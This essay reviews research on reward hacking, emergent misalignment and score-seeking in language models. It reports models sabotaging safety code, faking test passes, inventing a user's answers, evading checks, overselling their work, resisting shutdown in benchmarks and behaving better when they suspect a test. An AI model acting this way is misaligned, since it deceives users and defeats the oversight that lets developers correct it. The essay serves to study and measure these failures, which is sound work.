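The evidence that models seek reward comes mostly from tasks with an obvious grader. Most people use the same models in conversation or at work, where their output isn't scored, and find them polite and helpful. A model can behave both ways, because training can teach it to act differently in different situations. It is less clear how much of what a model learns on graded tasks carries over into ordinary use, or how well its behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in the other.

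### Good manners after learning to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. As expected, it learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined wrongdoers and feign agreement with its developers' rules, without being trained to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it tried to sabotage the work.

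When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds as well, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The term comes from an earlier experiment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) offers one interpretation, which is that the training brings out a broadly bad character and the model then acts as that character in many other situations. The large amount of fiction and news in a model's training data contains many such characters.

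Anthropic tried to repair the cheating model with RLHF. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it was programming.

Judging a model by its manner can therefore mislead. Anyone who chatted with the repaired model would have found it considerate, but would have been wrong to expect the same when it acted as an agent. Programming tasks can distinguish two models that are equally courteous in conversation, which further conversations can't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound model misbehaves in 1 per cent of programming tasks and the repaired model in 50 per cent. Ten tasks in a row without misbehaviour would then be more than 900 times as likely from the sound model.

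Learning to cheat on graded tasks doesn't always make a model misaligned more broadly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model did whatever it expected to score well, including harmful and deceptive things. But it appeared to behave well when no reward or grading was in view, and it showed no sign of the broad misalignment seen in the 2025 experiment. Someone who only chats with a model would not notice either the score-seeking or the broad misalignment.

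### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues studied how a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in particular contexts. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, such as one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

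The researchers also fine-tuned two models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction, up to 90% insecure code | With it, 20% insecure code | With it, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
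| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, even a model trained mostly on insecure code looked nearly harmless. Training on the insecure code first and on good conversations afterwards is a closer parallel to Anthropic's repair. Models trained this way could pass the standard questions, but even after 10,000 good conversations, a programming cue could bring the misalignment back.

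These experiments are small and artificial, and they used fine-tuning on examples rather than reinforcement learning. But they help explain Anthropic's result. Training on good conversations teaches a model how to behave in conversation, but may leave what it learned elsewhere largely intact.

### Permission to cheat

One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable, and they leave it out when people use the model. The Decoder reports that in the 2025 experiment, prompts that allowed reward hacking greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while prompts that strictly forbade hacking made the misbehaviour worse.

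The theory is that the instruction changes what the model learns from a successful cheat. Rewarding a cheat that the prompt forbids would also make the model more willing to break rules, whereas a cheat that the prompt allows is a way of following instructions. Anthropic says it already uses this method when training Claude, as a backstop against hacks that it fails to detect.

Inoculation doesn't stop models from cheating during training, so it also matters whether they stop once the instruction is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time while their training prompts included the instruction. When the researchers removed it for testing, the cheating almost stopped.

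*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced both of Anthropic's main findings in an openly available model with 70 billion weights. The model trained on programming problems with faulty tests, learned to hack those tests, and became more misaligned on evaluations such as whether it would frame a colleague. With an inoculating prompt, its misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. But the paper notes that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tried.

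The wording also has to be present in the training prompt. When the researchers instead gave the model the same message beforehand, through documents, it became more misaligned after learning to hack than it did with no remedy at all. Misalignment scores in individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The model's answers had been approving of reward hacking before reinforcement learning began, so they poorly predicted what it would learn.

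Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation often eliminated misalignment on ordinary tests, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the inoculating one. The prompts that brought it back included some harmless instructions and some that meant the opposite of the inoculating prompt. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own answers or when the examples included written reasoning. RLVR usually has both features, so the problem may be smaller there, but neither feature removed it in these experiments.

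Inoculation is therefore useful, but good behaviour on ordinary questions doesn't show that inoculation has worked everywhere. Developers also need to test the model in settings that look like its training tasks.

### Habits and flexible pursuit

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face started an argument about what can be inferred from such incidents about everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated heavily in METR's tests, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used it almost every day and couldn't recall seeing it cheat. He argued in August that a model which treated every request as a graded task would be nearly useless, because it would waste time looking for answer keys that don't exist. He wrote that any explanation has to account for the useful assistant as well as the attack.

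His own explanation separates fixed habits that reward leaves behind from flexible pursuit of reward. As with flattery, the test is whether the behaviour changes with new information. If a user says they are annoyed by reports that end on a confident claim of success, a model that writes them out of habit keeps doing so, whereas a model pursuing approval looks for something the user will like better.

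Nostalgebraist thinks that almost all the faults people meet in everyday use are habits. His main example is the mannered prose of Claude Fable 5. The model can acknowledge that a user dislikes its mannerisms and explain why they don't work for that user, but it has great difficulty stopping. ChatGPT's goblins seem to fit the same description.

He suspects that models flexibly pursue a score mainly when a task looks graded, much as people who gamed school exams don't look for a marking scheme at work. His evidence is partly anecdotal. When he gave a model a numerical score to raise, it raised the number in ways that missed the point. The results were much better when he gave it no score and presented the same criteria as an explanation of what he wanted. He presents the idea as a hypothesis that researchers could easily test.

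A researcher who worked on both the metagaming and the grader-gap studies strongly disagreed with nostalgebraist. He argued that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants, and that they hack rewards fairly regularly in ordinary coding. Nostalgebraist replied that he already accepted the first point, and that reward hacking in ordinary coding was compatible with his argument if it depended on context. The two agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests, but they still disagree about how often models flexibly pursue scores outside tests. The researcher also complained that it was hard to tell which observations would change nostalgebraist's mind.

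The distinction matters in practice because a model pursuing a score may find another method when one is blocked, whereas blocking a habit doesn't prompt this. Habits can still be harmful, since a model that always reports success will sometimes mislead people. As another commenter pointed out, more varied training could also teach habits that respond to more and more of the context, until they are hard to distinguish from pursuit of a score.

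John Schulman, one of the three researchers behind the gold-model experiment, suggests a spectrum rather than two separate kinds of behaviour. He guesses that most of a coding agent's helpful behaviour also comes from reinforcement learning, but with complex graders and prompts that resemble real work. At one end of the spectrum, the model can easily infer what the grader rewards and optimises hard for it. At the other, it can infer only that the grader rewards some mix of what a user would want, and behaving reasonably is the easiest way to score well.

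Schulman's suggestion explains good everyday behaviour without assuming that it survived despite training. It is less reassuring than it first appears, because models that predict their grader's preferences more accurately can gain more by following them.

Graded tasks also tend to be long and hard, with nobody checking in, whereas most everyday work involves frequent instructions from a person. One commenter sees few problems when he supervises models closely, but when he left one alone for hours to make a few hundred tests pass, it dropped 15 and faked passes on another ten. The length of the run, the lack of supervision and the target of passing every test could each have contributed, and this anecdote isn't enough to tell which did.

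### Different characters for different tasks

*RL creates split personas*, an earlier essay from August by the same team as *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, proposes another explanation, that a model learns to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn reward in each kind of situation. A character here includes values and also beliefs, such as a readiness to conclude that everything is a simulation.

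A crude calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each rewarded cheat on a programming task adds one point to a model's general tendency to cheat and one to its tendency to cheat on programming tasks. Each conversation in which the grader rewards honesty subtracts one point from the general tendency and one from the tendency to cheat in conversation. After a thousand of each, the general tendency is back at zero, but the model is 1,000 points more inclined to cheat on programming tasks and 1,000 points less inclined to cheat in conversation. If this is roughly right, more training in good conduct may never produce a model that behaves well everywhere while some tasks still reward misbehaviour.

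In a split model, the type of task is enough to trigger the behaviour, so the model need not reason about a grader. This differs from the idea of a single character that infers what each grader rewards.

To test the idea, the team wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would verify the answer, and the other said that a person would evaluate it. The team averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts, which gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from that activity while the model worked. Adding it pushed the model towards expecting automated grading, and subtracting it pushed the model towards expecting a human judge.

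With the push towards automated grading, the model more often took lethal action in a staged workplace scenario and more often killed characters in text adventures. It also gave more answers that it could identify as false on a test of common misconceptions, sometimes reasoning that the test looked like a trivia quiz and that such quizzes often count the misconception as correct. With the opposite push, it was much more likely to play fairly against a chess program it could hardly beat.

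The effects were mixed. When the model expected a human judge, it became more sycophantic and, to the researchers' surprise, hacked more on ImpossibleBench. Expecting automated grading made it less deceptive in the text adventures and slightly less likely to blackmail.

The team considered whether the model had merely learned from the push what would score well. That could explain the quiz answers, but an automated checker seems unlikely to reward killing someone. They therefore favour the explanation that the model's character changed more broadly, though they say they are unsure how to interpret the results.

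A reader then repeated part of the experiment and pointed out that the prompts had varied both the grader and the criterion. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the person judged its overall quality. The reader separated these two factors and compared each with a random direction.

| Direction | Lethal action, subtracted | Lethal action, added | Reward-hacking measure, subtracted | Reward-hacking measure, added |
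|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 88% | 13 | 23 |
| Machine or human judge | 72% | 72% | 12 | 23 |
| Correctness or quality | 56% | 78% | 18 | 15 |
| Random | 66% | 72% | 18 | 17 |

The model's lethal choices depended on whether it expected to be marked for correctness, and its reward hacking depended on whether it expected a machine to grade it. "Automated grading" therefore involved at least two influences rather than a single switch between good and bad character. These figures come from weak steering. At three times the strength, even steering in the random direction changed one harmful behaviour by 46 percentage points, so the results from stronger steering in the staged scenarios are less reliable.

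The experiment is still evidence that a model's expectations about grading can affect much more than its test scores. But it tested only one fairly small model that seldom reasons explicitly about graders, so it can't show how far this applies to the models in the Hugging Face attack.

### A good character under the wrong reward

If reinforcement learning can split a model's behaviour, developers might hope to prevent this by first giving the model a firm character. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. The original model rarely did either, so the researchers could easily check that the training had worked.

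They then rewarded the model for breaking its rules. In one set of runs, the grader rewarded it for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Halfway through training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests had risen from 8 to 82 per cent, while the character-trained models had reached 60 per cent. By the end, the character-trained models gave harmful answers about as often as the original. Rewarding the model for following its constitution on other prompts at the same time slowed the change further but still left the rate at 65 per cent.

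Character training changed the models' justifications for harmful answers more than it changed their behaviour. The trained models still recalled their rules, but before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning included such an argument before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often included no justification.

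Training on programming tasks that rewarded cheating had a similar result. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. On another set, automated monitors caught less of the character-trained models' cheating. Mixing in questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure, did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks.

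But the character partly survived. On short writing tasks with an obvious way to game the grading, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. In the runs that rewarded harmful answers, the original model came to lie more on a test of honesty, while the character-trained models barely did.

The researchers deliberately rewarded bad behaviour in a single model with only 20 billion weights, so their rates don't predict what happens in commercial training. The pattern still suggests how a model's considerate manner can be genuine but limited to some settings. It can persist in conversation because no later reward opposed it there, and give way on tasks where one did. The pattern also gives less reason to hope that decent aims learned from human writing will protect a model through later training.

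### Misconduct in real coding sessions

Experiments like these can't measure how often things go wrong for ordinary users. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session, and a second model challenged every verdict of severe misconduct.

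Transluce counted two kinds of misconduct. An agent oversold its work if it gave the user a materially better picture of that work than the evidence supported. It evaded monitoring if it weakened a check or review without permission. Transluce classed a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

| Sessions | Oversold, any degree | Oversold, severe | Evaded monitoring, any degree | Evaded monitoring, severe |
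|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a design, but a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer for each and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user, who had never seen the questions, asked where the answers had come from.

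The two sets of sessions differ so much that people on both sides of the August argument could be describing their own experience accurately. If every session had the rate of severe evasion found in the public sessions, a programmer would have a 62 per cent chance of seeing at least one case in 50 sessions. Transluce found none in more than 3,600 of its own sessions. Almost half of the public cases came from a single user, whose detailed rules about code review gave the agents far more rules to break.

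The lesser faults are common, with agents overselling their work in about a third of public sessions. This casts doubt on the impression that agents are reliable outside tests, but it doesn't show that they were seeking a score. In the severe cases of evasion, the agents often seemed overeager, reasoning that a small change didn't need the full procedure or that skipping a check was pragmatic. Either a habit of finishing quickly or a guess about what a grader would reward could produce this behaviour.

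The judges could see only the transcripts, so they sometimes couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered or whether the user had tacitly agreed to skip it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about four-fifths of the public sessions, and the published breakdown by model includes neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5, the two models that nostalgebraist uses regularly. Transluce warns against comparing the included models with one another, because people had given them different work.

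## What would count as evidence either way

Transcripts of coding sessions can show that an agent skipped a check, but seldom why it did so. They are even less useful for judging the extremity claim, because ordinary work rarely gives an agent the chance to pursue a score without limit. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks that offer this chance, at least on a small scale.

### Answers that favour self-preservation

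In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues used InstrumentalEval, their benchmark of 76 written scenarios, to look for signs of instrumental convergence, such as attempts to avoid shutdown, escape monitoring or self-replicate. They expected more of this behaviour in models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained by RLHF. In one case, a model told to make money turned to copying itself.

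A reading group that discussed the paper in May 2025 noted that reasoning models consistently showed these tendencies more often. But He and colleagues had not trained any models themselves, so they couldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The group thought the only sound comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. Some scenarios also hinted at unorthodox solutions, so a model might simply have been following the hint.

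*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) found that prompt wording strongly affects results on this benchmark. One version of each prompt ended by telling the model to put uninterrupted completion first and keep control of the resources it needed. Another ended by requiring transparency and forbidding deception or resistance to shutdown. A judge model then counted the answers that proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour. The table gives the results for three versions of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights.

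| Version | Told to put completion first | Told to be transparent and accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Tuned to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Tuned for long reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

When told to put completion first, the reasoning version gave fewer such answers than the instruction-following version. At 4 billion parameters, the reasoning version gave more, so these results don't support a simple link between training for reasoning and instrumental behaviour.

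One added instruction shouldn't stop a model that would preserve itself at any cost, so the low figures are evidence against the extremity claim. The evidence is weak because each model wrote only one answer per scenario and took no action, and because a model optimising for a good mark would also have followed the instruction.

### Two quantities to keep in balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested behaviour over a longer period. They had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, play simple text games lasting 100 steps. In one game, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random events pushed it up and down. Both models largely managed this and did nothing when no action was needed. One would expect the opposite from Bostrom's machine, which carries on after reaching its target.

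The models did much worse with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second, which ended 227 above its target. In another run, it added increasingly large amounts and finished 10,978 above target.

The scoring rules suggest that the model was not a paperclip maximiser, though it behaved like one. It earned one point for each unit it added and lost ten points for each unit by which the quantity exceeded its target. Near the end of the second run, it added 325 units in one step, gaining 325 points and losing more than 100,000. A model trying to raise its total score would have stopped adding units long before then.

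The model added 310 units, then 315, 320 and 325, although the rules set no limit on how much it could add at once. These small increases count against the possibility that it was pursuing only the points for adding units, since it could have earned more of them by entering an enormous number. That possibility arises because the game displayed gains and penalties separately and never gave a total. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may continue the pattern of its own recent actions. They also consider that it may fall back on maximising when unsure, perhaps because of how developers combine rewards in training.

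The study can't show how common such runs are. Each model played each game ten times, and some runs were successful throughout. The researchers picked out failures by reading the logs and didn't report overall rates. The paper calls the failures systematic, but a follow-up post, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, says that models "occasionally" flip into maximising one thing.

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

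A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, while a confused model should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study a wider range of tasks and models. They worked partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

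Models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family usually made at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

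Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that systems that optimise a fixed quantity are extremely rare among all possible systems of the relevant kind. The LessWrong writer RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, quotes the reply that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them.

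RobertM's main objection is that the share of a model's error that is "incoherent" is weak evidence about its goals. With a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all of the error would be incoherent, but the model would make hardly any errors and could still pursue a goal very effectively. Someone replying for the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

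The finding about long reasoning could also be interpreted as reflecting the questions rather than the models. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate but less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, which may explain the inconsistency.

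The most important limit of Hägele and colleagues' study for over-optimisation is that they believe their tasks defined success without serious flaws. They measured error on the software repairs by the number of failed unit tests, so a model that cheated to pass every test would have made no error. They worry that if the training objective is faulty, consistent error from that fault will dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore some evidence against models pursuing strange goals that nobody rewarded, but not against models pursuing a bad proxy.

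### Small worlds and simulated laws

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of simple grid games so that the agent earns a visible, deliberately faulty reward while a hidden one measures what the designers wanted. In a boat race, the agent earns the visible reward by crossing arrow tiles and the hidden one by going round the track.

Before training on the games, the Qwen2.5 models scored badly on both visible and hidden reward. After reinforcement learning, they stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion weights earned about 22 points of visible reward but almost no hidden reward, where full laps would have earned about 50. This is clear, small-scale evidence for the training claim.

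This result is poor evidence that models pursue a proxy score to extremes, because the trick didn't earn more visible reward than completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the game, averaged 24 points. The trained models settled on the first method that worked and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. Using larger models, prompting them to explore and making the rewards finer-grained didn't solve the problem.

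The prompts also did not state the aim of each game. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, so some of the failure came from not knowing what to do. Not understanding a game could also make a model look safe. In a game with an off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking seemed to accept being shut down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

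Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used 72 simulated systems of rules on subjects such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans, and a second model estimated the consequences and scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule to close it and continued training. For 32 of the systems, they used real regulations with later amendments removed. On average, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that those amendments had closed, without being asked to look for them.

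One system rewarded a traveller for saving money on flights. The model's plan included booking a cheaper journey that passed through the intended city, then skipping the last flight. It advised against linking a frequent-flyer account and recommended taking only hand luggage, because an airline sends checked bags to the ticket's final destination.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20. This delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found overall. The advice about frequent-flyer accounts suggests that the model planned around the penalties rather than ignoring them, and a heavier penalty has little effect on a plan that avoids it. The model considered the airline's interests only where the score included them.

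Training explains only part of the result. The untrained model, sampled the same number of times, found 54 per cent of the historical loopholes, and it did better than the trained model on the fictional rule systems. The setting was also entirely simulated, and Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real damage. Even taken at face value, the airline plan is gaming on a modest scale, since it saves one traveller money on one trip.

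### What each claim predicts

Behaviour in these experiments looked extreme for several reasons, including repetition, ignorance and ordinary cheating, and a good test has to separate them. For each claim, the table lists what to expect if it is true of a particular model or training method, and what to expect if it is false.

| Observation | Claim tested | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
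|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people judge the outputs as training pressure rises | Training | The proxy keeps rising while their judgement levels off or falls | Their judgement keeps rising with the proxy |
| The model comes to believe that its grader rewards something else | Motive | Its behaviour moves towards what it now thinks the grader rewards, even against users' wishes | Its behaviour stays the same or follows users' wishes |
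| The model believes that no grader is present | Motive | Behaviour that it adopted only to score well fades | Its habits and sincere aims continue |
| The model meets its target with time and resources to spare | Extremity | It keeps using them to make success more certain | It stops |
| A small gain in score would do great harm that the score ignores | Extremity | It takes the gain | It declines, or asks first |

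The gold-model experiment measured the gap between proxy score and quality with a neural network in place of human judges. Repeating it with people would be expensive because each step in training changes quality only slightly, and small changes take many comparisons to detect. If judges prefer the later model's answers 48 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons for the shortfall from 50 per cent to reach twice the standard error. The judges also need the time and facts to check an answer, and they shouldn't share the original raters' tastes, or both groups may approve of the same flattery.

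The grader-gap results fit the motive claim for some models, but finding a representation of a grader in a model's internal activity is weaker evidence. A commenter on the study by Højmark and colleagues suggests that a model may simply have learned from human writing to associate solving problems with being marked, as happens at school. Testing the model straight after pretraining would show how much of this association comes from pretraining. The commenter allows that reinforcement learning might strengthen the association because thinking about the grader is useful, which is close to the motive claim.

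Reasoning about graders seems to be rare in ordinary use. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses, and suggests that these are undercounts. The figures would be low if models rarely pursued scores, but also if they pursued them without writing it down. A better test would be to give a model the same job with and without signs of grading, and count how often a particular fault, such as overselling, appears. If the fault is a habit, it should appear about equally often in both conditions.

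**Stopping at the target.** In a test of whether a model stops at its target, continuing must not lower the score. The runaway additions in BioBlue did lower it, so they look more like a mistake than an attempt to score higher. Bostrom's counting machine suggests a better design, in which an agent finishes a job, learns that the work is 99.99 per cent certain to pass, and may use spare computing time on checks that would raise this to 99.999 per cent. Stopping there would be moderate behaviour, while checking until the budget runs out would show some of what the extremity claim predicts, though not that the agent would harm anyone to gain more certainty.

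**Side effects.** A test of the extremity claim needs a harm that the score doesn't count, because even a ruthless maximiser would avoid harm that lowered its score. Suppose an agent has passed 999 of 1,000 tests and could pass the last by deleting a user's only backups to free some space. Deleting them knowingly would support the claim, and refusing would count strongly against it. The agent must know what the files are, because otherwise the test measures carelessness. The grid games included a small version of this test, in which an agent could push a box into a position it couldn't be moved back from. Nobody had told the models that this mattered, so we can learn little from their mistakes about what they would sacrifice for a higher score.

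### Observations that settle little

Polite conversation is poor evidence about a model's aims because, as the earlier calculation showed, both models with good aims and models that have only learned courtesy are polite. Some less obvious kinds of evidence have a similar weakness.

A single spectacular incident attracts attention partly because someone selected it from many uneventful runs. Suppose a confused agent has a one-in-a-million chance in each session of doing something that looks like ruthless pursuit of a score. In ten million sessions, we would expect about ten such cases even if no agent was pursuing a score ruthlessly. The incident does prove that the behaviour is possible, and it may do real damage. To learn what caused it, researchers need to run the same situation many times and then change one thing, such as the scoring. An accident is more likely if the agent does something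 different on each run, and pursuit is more likely if it keeps finding new routes to the same score.

A low cheating rate on a well-known test may mean that a model rarely cheats, or that its developers trained away the shortcuts in that test. Testing the model on unfamiliar kinds of work with new shortcuts would help to distinguish these explanations. The number of attempts also matters. Thaman's benchmark gave each model 75 tasks or chains of tasks. A model that cheats on 4 per cent of them, independently each time, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 75 without cheating.

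Asking a model about its aims is unreliable because training also rewards some answers about aims more than others. A model seeking approval and a model with good aims would both deny seeking approval. Even a sincere model may judge its own conduct badly. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative. A model's written reasoning is more useful, as the case of the misunderstood off-switch shows, but mainly because it suggests explanations that can be tested by other means.

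### Models that suspect a test

All these tests are harder to interpret if the model recognises them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced results on alignment tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments that changed this awareness directly. Removing it made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common.

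Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of evaluation runs, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

In ordinary use the model might suspect a test only 5 per cent of the time, so it would misbehave in about 19 per cent of cases, four times the rate measured in the evaluation. If its successor spotted every test, the measured rate would drop to 1 per cent, and the developer might report an improvement although nothing had improved for users.

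Developers can't easily correct for this effect, because they see only the suspicions that a model writes down. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may have written down its suspicions less often.

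It is also hard to tell what situation a model suspects it is in. OpenAI notes that one of its models referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in its reasoning. A model that thinks it is in training might try to earn a reward, while one that thinks it is in a final evaluation might try to get released.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well. CheatBench found no drop in cheating among agents that said they suspected an honesty test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that an OpenAI model in capabilities training often correctly identified alignment tests, reasoned about them at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway. An alarming result can also be less informative if the model suspects a test, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may treat a murder in it as part of the story.

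More realistic tests help, but they are unlikely to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested because, as a note to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* points out, any capable language model will weigh different explanations of where its input came from. It is more practical to vary the suspicion and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers can do this by using real requests from ordinary work, or by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Good behaviour that continues under both conditions is much better evidence than good behaviour in an obvious test. Suppressing internal activity can have unrelated effects, though, so researchers should compare it with an equally strong random change.

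### When every good result counts as pretence

Test awareness is a reason to discount good results, but not to take every good result as a sign that the model is pretending. If good behaviour counts as evidence of danger just as bad behaviour does, no result can count against the suspicion. Taken that far, the suspicion also yields no predictions, because a model that pretends perfectly in every test and every real task behaves exactly like one that isn't pretending.

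Probability theory rules out learning from only one kind of result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is hiding bad aims. They expect a 10 per cent chance of misbehaviour in a coming test, and misbehaviour would raise their estimate to 80 per cent. The average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the 30 per cent they started with. If the model behaves well, their estimate must therefore fall to

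(0.30 − 0.10 × 0.80) / 0.90 = 24.4%

If they think the model is so careful that misbehaviour has only a 1 per cent chance of showing, good behaviour lowers their estimate only to 29.5 per cent. Strong suspicion of pretence can make a good result almost worthless as evidence, but the result is evidence of bad aims only if a pretender was more likely to behave well than a model with good aims. That can happen, for example, when a model behaves much better in obvious tests than in comparable real work.

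Someone who dismisses every bad result as a contrived scenario, a confused prompt or role-play has also made their view impossible to test.

The suspicion that a model is only pretending to behave well can be tested if the person who holds it says when the pretence should fail. A model that behaves well only to please its grader should act differently once it believes the grader wants something else, and one that behaves well only when watched should act differently when it thinks nobody is watching. The two sides in the August argument over the Hugging Face attack could settle part of it by agreeing on an experiment in advance. They would give the model the same everyday requests in versions that do and don't look graded, and each person would say beforehand what difference in behaviour would change their mind.
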